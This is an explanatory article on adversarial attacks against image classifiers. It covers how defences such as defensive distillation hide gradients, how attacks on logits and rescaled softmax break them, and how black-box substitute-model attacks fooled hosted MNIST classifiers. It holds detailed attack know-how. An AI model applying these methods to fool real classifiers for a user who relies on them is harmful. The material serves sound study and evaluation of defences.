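# Do defences that hide gradients or smooth outputs resist black-box adversarial attacks?

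## What hidden gradients are and what a black-box attacker can see

Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a machine-learning model assigns them the wrong label. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the term to work by Szegedy and colleagues around 2014 on deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition. These networks mislabelled inputs after changes that a person barely notices.

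Most attacks find such changes by following a gradient, a calculation of how the model's error changes with each pixel. Many proposed defences interfere with that calculation by flattening the model's outputs, adding a step before the model that can't be differentiated, or adding randomness. The gradient then no longer leads the attack to those changes. But the model may be no more reliable than before, and the defence may have no effect on an attacker who never used the gradient.

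The field has no agreed definition of an adversarial example. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers a broad one: an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, with no mention of how large the change may be. Work on defences needs something testable, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask for two things. The altered image x' must lie close to the original x, and the model's label for x' must differ from the true label of x. With a perturbation budget ε as the limit on distance, this becomes

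‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and c(x') ≠ y

where c(x') is the model's label and y the correct one. (Some authors compare c(x') with the model's own label for x, as Gomes (2022) does in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The two versions agree whenever the model was right to begin with.)

Distance can be measured in several ways, and Serban and colleagues list the usual three: L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under L∞, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

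### Following the gradient on two pixels

A classifier's last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the classifier outputs the most probable class as its label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. The loss is close to zero when p is near one and grows as p falls.

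Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier with two classes:

z_cat = 4x₁, z_dog = 2x₂ + 1

The image x = (0.6, 0.5) has the true label cat. Its logits are 2.4 for cat and 2.0 for the other class, so softmax gives cat a probability p_cat of about 60%, and the loss is 0.51. The input gradient is the rate at which this loss changes as each pixel changes, with the model's parameters held fixed. Training uses a different gradient, which holds the image fixed and varies the parameters. For this image, the input gradient is −(1 − p_cat) · (4, −2), or about (−1.61, +0.80). Darkening the first pixel therefore raises the loss, and brightening the second raises it half as fast.

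Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using only the signs of these numbers. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

With ε = 0.1 this gives x' = (0.5, 0.6). The logits become 2.0 and 2.2, so the label changes to dog. The budget limits x' to a small square around x, and the label changes at only this corner, so an attacker who picked one of the four corners at random would fail three times in four.

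As the number of pixels grows, the attack gets stronger and guessing gets weaker. FGSM shifts the gap between the logits by ε times the summed sizes of the weights, here 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6, and that sum grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an ε of 8/255 would shift the gap by about 4.8 even if the weights averaged only 0.05 in size. Random noise within the same limit would mostly cancel out. For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible change within that limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on such a classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and at ε = 0.25 the error rose to 99%.

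A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at the starting image can mislead after a short distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps of size α, computes the gradient afresh after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as repeated FGSM:

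xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where Π is the pulling back. With α = 0.04 the two-pixel image moves to (0.56, 0.54) and then to (0.52, 0.58), where the label is already dog. The next step lands on (0.48, 0.62), outside the budget, and the projection returns it to (0.5, 0.6).

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That makes PGD a reasonable test of a defence as long as the gradients reflect the loss, but masking defences break that link.

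An attacker can also use the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. This loss is the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class, and the label changes when it falls below zero. In the example, it goes from 0.4 to −0.2. An attacker who computes it on the logits bypasses the softmax, and sometimes a gradient attack works only this way.

### How a gradient goes missing

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences whose models lack useful gradients. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that, with gradient masking, the gradient at the input does not line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. A masked gradient can therefore be large without helping an attacker.

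The simplest case is a gradient that vanishes. Multiplying both logits of the cat-dog classifier by 100 makes them 240 and 200 at x, and the probability of dog falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic then rounds the probability of cat to exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the original image, and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the multiplication changed no labels. The point (0.5, 0.6) is still labelled dog, with logits of 200 for cat and 220 for dog. The margin between the logits still has a gradient, (400, −200), so an attacker who lowers the margin takes the same step as before.

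Gradients can be hidden unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting data, because the models often put so much of their confidence on one class that the number formats in use could not represent the remainder. Long computations can also make gradients unusable. Athalye and colleagues describe defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next round. If every round halves the gradient, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains after fifty rounds, while a gradient that doubles every round becomes too large to use.

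Other defences break the gradient with an operation that has no useful derivative. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a paper on a method for estimating robustness, gives bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression as typical examples. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, so the output changes in steps as the input changes, with a slope of zero on every step and no defined slope at the edges. Suppose the cat-dog classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. Its gradient at x is then zero, but rounding leaves both (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) unchanged, so the old adversarial example still works.

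Randomness spoils the gradient differently. If a defence shifts or resizes the image at random, or draws part of the network at random, then each gradient that an attacker computes belongs to one draw, and the model will answer with another. (The two-pixel classifier is too simple to show this under added noise. A linear model has gradients of the same sign everywhere, so the noise has nothing to scramble.)

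These categories overlap somewhat. Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when they are missing or wrong, including because of numerical breakdown, whereas *On Extensions of CLEVER* describes a numerical failure as a vanishing gradient. Here, "vanishing" covers both saturation and depth. Athalye and colleagues also reserve "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking. But some networks learn gradients that point the wrong way during training, without any design component that causes this. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts these accidental cases as masking too, and the difference hardly matters to an attacker.

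### Three properties that go by the name "smooth"

Papers on defences often call a model smooth, and the word can mean very different things.

Saturated outputs are smooth close to the data and perhaps nowhere else. With the logits multiplied by 100, the probability of cat is flat around x. It is still 99.995% halfway along the line to x', but it drops through 50% two thirds of the way along and is about two in a billion at x'. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes such defended models as very smooth near their training points, where the gradients are zero and an attacker has no direction to follow. Some training methods encourage flatness directly by penalising the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel. As Gomes explains, the size of that table approximates an upper bound on how far the logits can move under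 a small change to the input. But a derivative describes the model at a single point, while the attacker's budget is a finite distance, and there is no guarantee that the model stays flat over that distance.

A more demanding property is that outputs change slowly over the entire budget. Mądry and colleagues build their approach on this: if the loss is low for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever information it uses. In the two-pixel classifier, an image is safe if its margin exceeds ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The image (0.6, 0.5) fails because its margin of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.6. The image (0.8, 0.4) is safe, with a margin of 1.4.

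"Slowly" has to mean slowly compared with the margin. If the logits are divided by 100 (a softmax temperature of 100), the probability of cat falls only from 50.1% to 49.95% between x and x', but the label still changes. For a linear model, one can check this condition with a line of arithmetic. For a deep network, nobody can try every perturbation, so a low loss under PGD is evidence that the condition holds, but not proof.

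Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input, for instance a thousand, and combines the answers. This gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. A defence that only adds noise to its input has no such guarantee.

### What each attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues withhold only the random draws that the model will make at test time, though the attacker still knows their distribution. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights or gradients. Serban and colleagues note that assumptions can still differ about how often this attacker may query the model and what the model returns.

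A black-box attacker is best placed when the model returns scores (probabilities or logits), because the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing scores at nearby inputs. For example, the original cat-dog classifier gives cat a probability of 60.8% at (0.61, 0.5) and 58.9% at (0.59, 0.5), so increasing the first pixel's value makes cat more likely. Two queries per input value are enough to estimate the whole gradient without access to the weights. The image with 3,072 values would need 6,144 queries for one step, so practical attacks have to use fewer. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* records a hypothesis that attackers with class probabilities are only slightly weaker than white-box attackers.

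Masking can also hinder an attacker who estimates the slope from two queries. If the logits are multiplied by 100, both queries return a probability of exactly 1, and the attacker can't measure the slope unless the model also returns its logits. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) gives its attacker the logits but no knowledge of the parameters. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 hides a nudge of 0.01 but not one of 0.1.

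A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class. Papernot and colleagues consider this attacker more realistic than one who sees probabilities, because labels are more often available, but also weaker, because a label reveals less about the model. The attacker can still find adversarial examples. *PDPGD* (2021) describes an attack that starts from an input the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original. Suppose the attacker knows that the classifier labels (0.2, 0.8) as dog. The point halfway to x is (0.4, 0.65), which is also labelled dog. Halfway again is (0.5, 0.575), which is still labelled dog and is within 0.1 of x on both pixels, so two queries have produced an adversarial example. The same two queries also succeed if the defender multiplies the logits by 100 or rounds the pixels. Real images have thousands of dimensions, where a straight line usually meets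 the boundary too far from the original. The attacker then has to search along the boundary for a closer point, which takes many more queries.

The most restricted attacker receives nothing from the target while crafting the example and works on a substitute model instead. Imagine a home-made classifier with logits 3x₁ for cat and 3x₂ for dog. Its weights are wrong, but its gradient at x has the right signs, and FGSM on it produces (0.5, 0.6), which fools the target too. Examples often carry over between real models in this way, a property known as transferability. (Papernot and colleagues mix the two kinds of access, in that they train their substitute on labels obtained from the target.)

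An attacker with the weights can compute the scores, and an attacker with the scores can read off the label, so more access should never produce a worse attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that when a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, it was probably following a bad gradient.

Hiding gradients can stop an attacker who has full access to the model but fail against one who has almost none. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, give the example of a model that outputs 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. An attacker can make a tiny change to the image and see whether the probability of cat rises. If the model outputs only "airplane", the attacker loses this signal, but the model still misclassifies every image it got wrong before. Masking hides the directions to nearby errors without removing the errors, so an attacker who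 gets those directions from another source can still reach them.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* concludes from this that a transfer attack can evade any defence that obstructs the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's mistakes. The argument is only partly sound. The mistakes do remain, but whether a particular substitute model leads to them, or a particular attacker can make the necessary queries, has to be tested and can differ from one defence to the next.

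### Counting successes and queries

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack, staying within its budget, flips 540 of these, robust accuracy is 36%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up with a wrong label. In this example, it is 60% if only the 900 correctly labelled images are attacked and 64% if all 1,000 are. Zhang and colleagues attack every image, including those the model already got wrong, because a randomised model may well get them right on its next run.

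Both figures depend on the attack as well as the model. A robust accuracy of 36% means that one attack failed on 360 images. A better attack might succeed on some of them, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true one. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry because one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

Robust accuracy figures for black-box attacks also need a query budget, the number of times an attack may query the target for one input. Queries cost money on a paid service, and Papernot and colleagues add that making many of them may exceed a quota or attract the defender's attention. Robust accuracy measured at 100 queries per image may be lower at 10,000. A per-input budget doesn't suit substitute-model attacks very well, because the attacker may query the target to train the substitute once and then submit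 each finished example a single time.

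## Defensive distillation and why its gradients vanish

Multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 makes its gradient vanish without changing any labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, produced almost the same effect through training, although their goal was a network whose outputs change little when its input changes a little. Their defence cut the success rate of a strong attack from over 95% to under 1%, but it was broken after about eight months.

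### Training one network on another's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress models. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on the output probabilities of a large one. These probabilities hold more information than labels do. If the large network sees a badly written 7 and outputs 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the small network learns that the two digits can look alike.

The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and relies on a modified softmax, which divides the logits by a temperature T:

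pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Two classes whose logits differ by 5 get 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 54% and 46% at T = 30. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the correct labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on its own training images, still at T, and record the probabilities as "soft labels".
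3. Train a second network, the student, on the same images at the same T, with the soft labels as its targets.
4. Deploy the student at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to prevent overfitting. Training on hard labels pushes the probability of every class but the correct one towards zero, even for an 8 that looks like a 3, whereas soft labels let the student give the 3 some probability. They also noted that a perfectly trained student would just reproduce its teacher. Any benefit from distillation therefore has to come from imperfect training, and they relied on experiments to show that the benefit existed.

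Their other argument was about sensitivity. Differentiating the softmax at temperature T gives

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

and they concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every one of these derivatives. That isn't true in general. With two classes the expression reduces to p(1 − p)/T times the slope of the gap between the logits. For a gap of 5, the factor p(1 − p)/T is 0.0066 at T = 1 and 0.035 at T = 2, so the derivative grows about fivefold before it eventually shrinks. A bigger problem is that training doesn't leave the logits fixed. And the deployed student runs at T = 1 anyway. The authors' intuition was that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity, though they said that this needed further formal analysis.

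### The original results

They tested the defence on MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their undefended nine-layer networks correctly classified 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

For the attack they used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had published earlier. It picks a wrong class as its target, uses the Jacobian to rank the input values by how much they help that class, changes the most useful ones by a large amount, and repeats. It gave up after changing 112 values. With 100 images and nine wrong classes for each, every network faced 900 attempts. These are the success rates that Papernot and colleagues tabulated:

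| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at T = 1 barely helped on MNIST and did not help at all on CIFAR-10, so the protection depends on raising the temperature. Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at T = 100.

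The original paper also contains signs that the gradients vanished because the softmax was saturated. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when the network was distilled at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. The paper presents this change as evidence of a smoother model, but the network had also become extremely confident, as happens when a softmax saturates. At T = 20, its accuracy was 81.39% and its average confidence, with wrong answers counted as zero, was 81.06%. It was therefore about 99.6% confident, on average, in the answers it got right.

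The authors did not expect an arms race, and wrote that even an attacker who knew about the distillation had no clear way to exploit it.

### How a logit gap of 150 erases the gradient

Suppose the student learns to assign 99.3% probability to an image's correct class while training at T = 30. With two classes, the softmax inputs must then differ by about 5. Those inputs are the logits divided by 30, so the logits themselves must differ by about 150.

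At deployment the division disappears and the logits stay as they are. The wrong class now gets a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰, or 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −(1/T) · p_wrong · ∇ₓg

where g is the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one. Once p_wrong is zero, so is the gradient, however steeply the gap itself changes with the image.

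A 64-bit format can store positive numbers as small as about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, including e⁻¹⁵⁰. But rounding causes errors at much smaller logit gaps than underflow does. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap passes about 17. If the software computes the gradient by adding a contribution from each logit, the correct class's contribution is then lost, and the remaining gradient may point in the wrong direction.

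*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured how much distillation enlarges the logits. The sum of the absolute values of an image's ten logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much. The paper also found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. If the gap between the original and target classes' logits falls steadily from 150 to zero along such a line, the model's reported confidence stays at 100% for almost nine tenths of the way.

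Ordinary networks have a milder form of the same problem. Carlini and Wagner compared several losses on an undistilled MNIST network. For a randomly chosen target class, the margin loss led to an adversarial example in 44% of cases when computed on the probabilities and in every case when computed on the logits.

### Getting the gradient back

The first published break of defensive distillation appeared in July 2016 in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The defence's developers had told Carlini and Wagner that the JSMA used against distilled networks worked on the softmax output, although JSMA as first published works on the logits. The softmax version fails because the softmax saturates. The logit version avoids that problem but still fails, because it gives equal weight to every class, including those with no chance of being predicted.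 It may skip a pixel change that raises the target's logit by 10 because the change also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, even if the probability of that class stays practically zero. Larger logits make this more common.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and attacking the resulting probabilities. With two small changes to how it picks pixels, the attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded in 86% of attempts against an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels. Distillation therefore gave no protection against this attack. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the results don't show that distillation makes a network easier to fool.

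Suppose an ordinary network has a logit gap of 5 on some image, and a distilled network's gap is 30 times as large on every image. Dividing the distilled logits by T = 30 brings the gap back to 5 and the wrong class's probability back to 0.7%. The division also puts a factor of 1/T in the gradient, which cancels the thirtyfold steeper slope of the logits, so the two networks have the same gradient at every image. An attacker who has the weights can divide the logits in a private copy of the model, use it to craft adversarial images, and send them to the deployed model, which assigns the same labels as the copy.

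The longer of the two papers by Carlini and Wagner computes the loss on the logits instead. For an image x and a target class t, their L2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0)

The first term keeps the change small. The second is the margin loss for one chosen target class, and it reaches zero when that class scores as high as the best of the others. A search over the constant c balances the two. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), a study of image-captioning systems, compares the derivatives of losses on probabilities and on logits. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which vanishes as p nears 0 or 1. A loss on the logits has a constant derivative of −1 with respect to the target's logit until that logit is the highest.

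Carlini and Wagner built similar attacks for L0 and L∞. All three, including the L2 attack, reached the target class on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks distilled at T = 100. The earlier attacks all failed on the same networks. Even L-BFGS, the optimisation method used to find the first adversarial examples, worked again once its loss used the logits or a rescaled softmax.

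To divide by T, the attacker must know or guess the training temperature. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, describe a later loss that removes this requirement. It divides the logits by the gap between the two largest ones and treats that gap as a constant during differentiation. A gap of 150 becomes a gap of 1, so the wrong class gets a probability of 27% whatever temperature the defender used. In their own version, they derive the rescaled gap from an analysis of floating-point error, and they report stronger attacks with it than with cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

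### How far the decision boundary moved

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large a change it needed, so their 100% success rate doesn't show whether distillation helped. A defence that doubled the necessary change would still have helped somewhat. It is more informative to compare each image's distance to the decision boundary, where two logits tie for first place and the label changes, with and without distillation.

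Changing the temperature of a trained network doesn't change the labels it predicts, so the student has the same decision boundary at T = 1 as at T = 30. Training at a high temperature needn't move the boundary either. Multiplying the weights and biases of an ordinary network's last layer by T produces a network that gives the same probabilities at temperature T as the original gave at temperature 1. Training at temperature T could simply produce this scaled copy. Real training won't do so exactly, because the learning rate and starting weights interact with the scale, and the student is trained on different labels. How much the boundary moves in practice therefore has to be measured.

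These are the average changes that Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class. L0 counts changed pixels, and the other two use pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

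On MNIST, the changes needed to fool the distilled network were 13% to 25% larger. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That conclusion fits the MNIST results better than those on CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance rose by about 80% and the L∞ distance by nearly as much. But an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is less than 3 of the 255 steps per value, which a person would hardly see. The distances are also only upper bounds on the smallest change that would work.

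The first evaluation had suggested a far bigger gain. Papernot and colleagues estimated that fooling their MNIST network into the easiest wrong class required changing 1.55% of the pixels without distillation and 13.79% with it at T = 20. In a 784-pixel image, that is about 12 pixels and about 108. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, also using the easiest wrong class, needed to change 8.5 pixels on an ordinary network and 10 on one distilled at T = 100. The original attack stopped at a limit of 112 pixels, so the average of 108 probably consists mostly of failed searches.

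They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original experiment, their version of JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose. The distance their L2 attack found, however, was nearly uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). If distillation had pushed the decision boundary away from the images, both attacks would have become harder at high temperatures. The original experiment therefore measured what JSMA could do, but gave little evidence of how close misclassified inputs were to the images.

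All of this evidence comes from the white-box setting. Attackers who never see the weights can also fool distilled networks, for instance with examples crafted on an ordinary network.

### Why some simple attacks still fail

One of Carlini and Wagner's results doesn't fit the scaling argument. They reported that dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) effective, and said they could not explain why. If the rescaled network were exactly like an ordinary network, FGSM should work equally well on both.

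Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that a targeted version of FGSM, a one-step attack, gets past defensive distillation without any rescaling. (An earlier paper had observed this too but could not explain it.) The targeted version lowers the loss of a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss of the correct class. In the example with a gap of 150, the loss for the wrong class is −ln(e⁻¹⁵⁰) = 150, and it falls by one for every unit by which the gap shrinks, so the targeted attack gets a full-strength gradient where the untargeted attack gets zero.

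But Carlini and Wagner's sign attack was also targeted, and they found that its gradients were almost always zero. The difference may come from the software. A program that computes the logarithm directly from the logits gets 150, while one that computes the probability first rounds it to zero and has no usable logarithm to differentiate. Neither paper tests this explanation, and it would not explain the failure after rescaling.

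Katzir and Elovici describe the defence as highly effective against untargeted attacks. This is true of attacks that raise the cross-entropy loss of the correct class. But the defence does not stop an attacker who will accept any wrong label, because a targeted attack produces one.

They also conclude, too broadly, that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making the network impossible to train, because these attacks use the same gradients that training needs. A defender can finish training and then put a non-differentiable step, such as rounding the pixels, in front of the model. A network with usable gradients can also resist attack if no misclassified input lies within the perturbation budget.

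### Tests on other data and later use

Other groups soon tried the defence on malware detection, where each input records which features a program has, and got conflicting results. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017) reports that adversarial changes had much less effect on a model distilled at T = 10 than on one distilled at T = 2. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reports no added robustness at T = 10 and a drop in accuracy from 93% to 91.6%. With a second malware detector, distillation at the same temperature produced a false-positive rate of 100%, which made the detector useless even without an attack. The 2019 paper also notes that distillation had worked less well in earlier malware experiments than in those on images.

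A positive result of this kind is weak evidence, because saturation alone can defeat an attack that depends on the softmax. The negative result is stronger evidence, and suggests that masking by distillation is unreliable even against attacks that don't try to get around it, at least at moderate temperatures. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* relays a doubt about whether distillation suits text at all, because attacks on text use gradients only to pick out important words and don't add them to the input.

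The same survey, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), describes an extended version of the defence intended to avoid gradient masking. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes that extension as a response to numerical instabilities in the original.

Defensive distillation is still used as a baseline and is sometimes recommended. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, advises combining it with adversarial training and attack detection. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that it cut attack success by 38% on medical models, compared with 58% for adversarial training, and describes the protection as moderate and limited to less aggressive attacks. The 38% reduction would be evidence of robustness if the attacks had used rescaled logits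 or a loss on the logits. With an ordinary cross-entropy attack, gradient underflow could produce the same reduction even if the network still misclassified the same inputs as before.

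## Transfer from a substitute model to defended classifiers

An attacker who can't see a distilled network's weights can't divide its logits by the temperature or compute a loss on them. But they can train an ordinary network on the same task, use a gradient attack to find adversarial examples for it, and submit those to the distilled network, hoping it makes the same mistakes. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues showed that this works even when the attacker starts with about a hundred images and gets only labels from the target.

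### Training a substitute on the target's labels

The attacker has to get labelled training data out of the target without an enormous number of queries. Random images don't help. When Papernot and colleagues queried a target with Gaussian noise, their substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally receives. Their procedure starts from a few real images and uses the half-trained substitute to choose further queries:

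1. Collect a small seed set, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a network architecture that suits the task.
3. Query the target for the label of every image in the set.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on those labels.
5. For every image x in the set, add a new image x + λ · sign(J(x)), where J(x) is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for the class that the target gave x.
6. Go back to step 3 with the larger set, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

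The attacker then runs FGSM on the finished substitute and sends the results to the target.

Step 5 puts the new queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, because labels there reveal more about the target's decision boundary. The substitute doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its boundaries are close to the target's. With a positive step size λ, each new image moves deeper into its own class. Papernot and colleagues got better substitutes by switching the sign of λ every few rounds, so that images also move towards the boundary. After nine rounds, a substitute trained this way agreed with a neural-network target on 89% of test images, compared with 78% under the original procedure.

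Each round doubles the set, so 100 seed images become 100 · 2¹⁰ = 102,400 queries after ten rounds. To avoid this, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of images from the set, each with the same chance, and augments only those. They let the set double for three rounds and then added 400 images in each of the other seven:

100 · 2³ + 400 · (10 − 3) = 800 + 2,800 = 3,600

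Using fewer queries lowered the substitute's agreement with the target from 89% to 83%, which is still higher than the original procedure achieved with far more queries.

### Attacks on three hosted models

MetaMind, Amazon and Google offered services that trained a classifier on a customer's data and let the customer query it with new inputs. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to each service and attacked the resulting model without knowing how the service had trained it. None of the three services used a defence. The models belonged to the researchers' own accounts, so the experiment tested automatic training services rather than a product that anyone relied on.

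The MetaMind model had an accuracy of 94.97%. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute in six rounds, starting from 150 MNIST test images. The substitute classified only 81.20% of digits correctly, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples crafted on it. They then replaced the seed set with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute's accuracy was only 67.00%, but the MetaMind model still misclassified 78.72% of the examples crafted on it.

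The attacks on Amazon and Google used logistic regression, a linear classifier, as the substitute. With 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and the Google model 88.94%. With 2,000 queries and both refinements, the rate for Google rose to 97.72%, while Amazon's hardly changed. Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but the attack used only the labels. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, so the substitute was an unusually good match.

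These rates make the attack look somewhat more effective than it was. They count all the test images, including the 8% or so that the Amazon and Google models misclassified without any attack. The allowed perturbation was also large. At ε = 0.3, every pixel can change by almost a third of the range from black to white. A person can still read the digit, but the change is visible.

Papernot and colleagues' figures suggest that the substitute's architecture has some effect on the attack, although they concluded that it has little. In a local test at ε = 0.4, a substitute with the same architecture as the target achieved 76%, other networks with convolutional layers (the usual choice for images) achieved 61% to 66%, and networks without them achieved only 43% to 54%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design but uses a convolutional network loses perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points.

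### Distilled and adversarially trained targets

The hosted services offered no way to distil a model, so Papernot and colleagues trained distilled MNIST networks themselves, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they computed it on these networks with full access to the weights, but it succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on a substitute.

The scaling argument explains why. If a distilled network is an ordinary network with larger logits, both return the same labels, so the attacker trains the same substitute and sends the same examples with or without distillation. The substitute learns from those labels at the ordinary softmax temperature, so its softmax doesn't saturate as the distilled network's does, and its gradients remain usable.

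The attacker with less access did better in this comparison, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. However, the comparison did not use the best attack for each kind of access. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits succeeds on every image when the attacker has the weights. The substitute attack shows that distilled networks are also vulnerable when the attacker doesn't have the weights.

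Papernot and colleagues ran the same test on adversarial training, in which the defender crafts adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. A rough version on Google's service, with a large batch of examples added only occasionally, did nothing: the model misclassified 100% of the examples from a six-round substitute. For a proper version they trained MNIST networks locally and added FGSM examples at every step. These are the success rates of FGSM against the defended networks:

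| ε in training | ε in attack | Crafted on the target | Crafted on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

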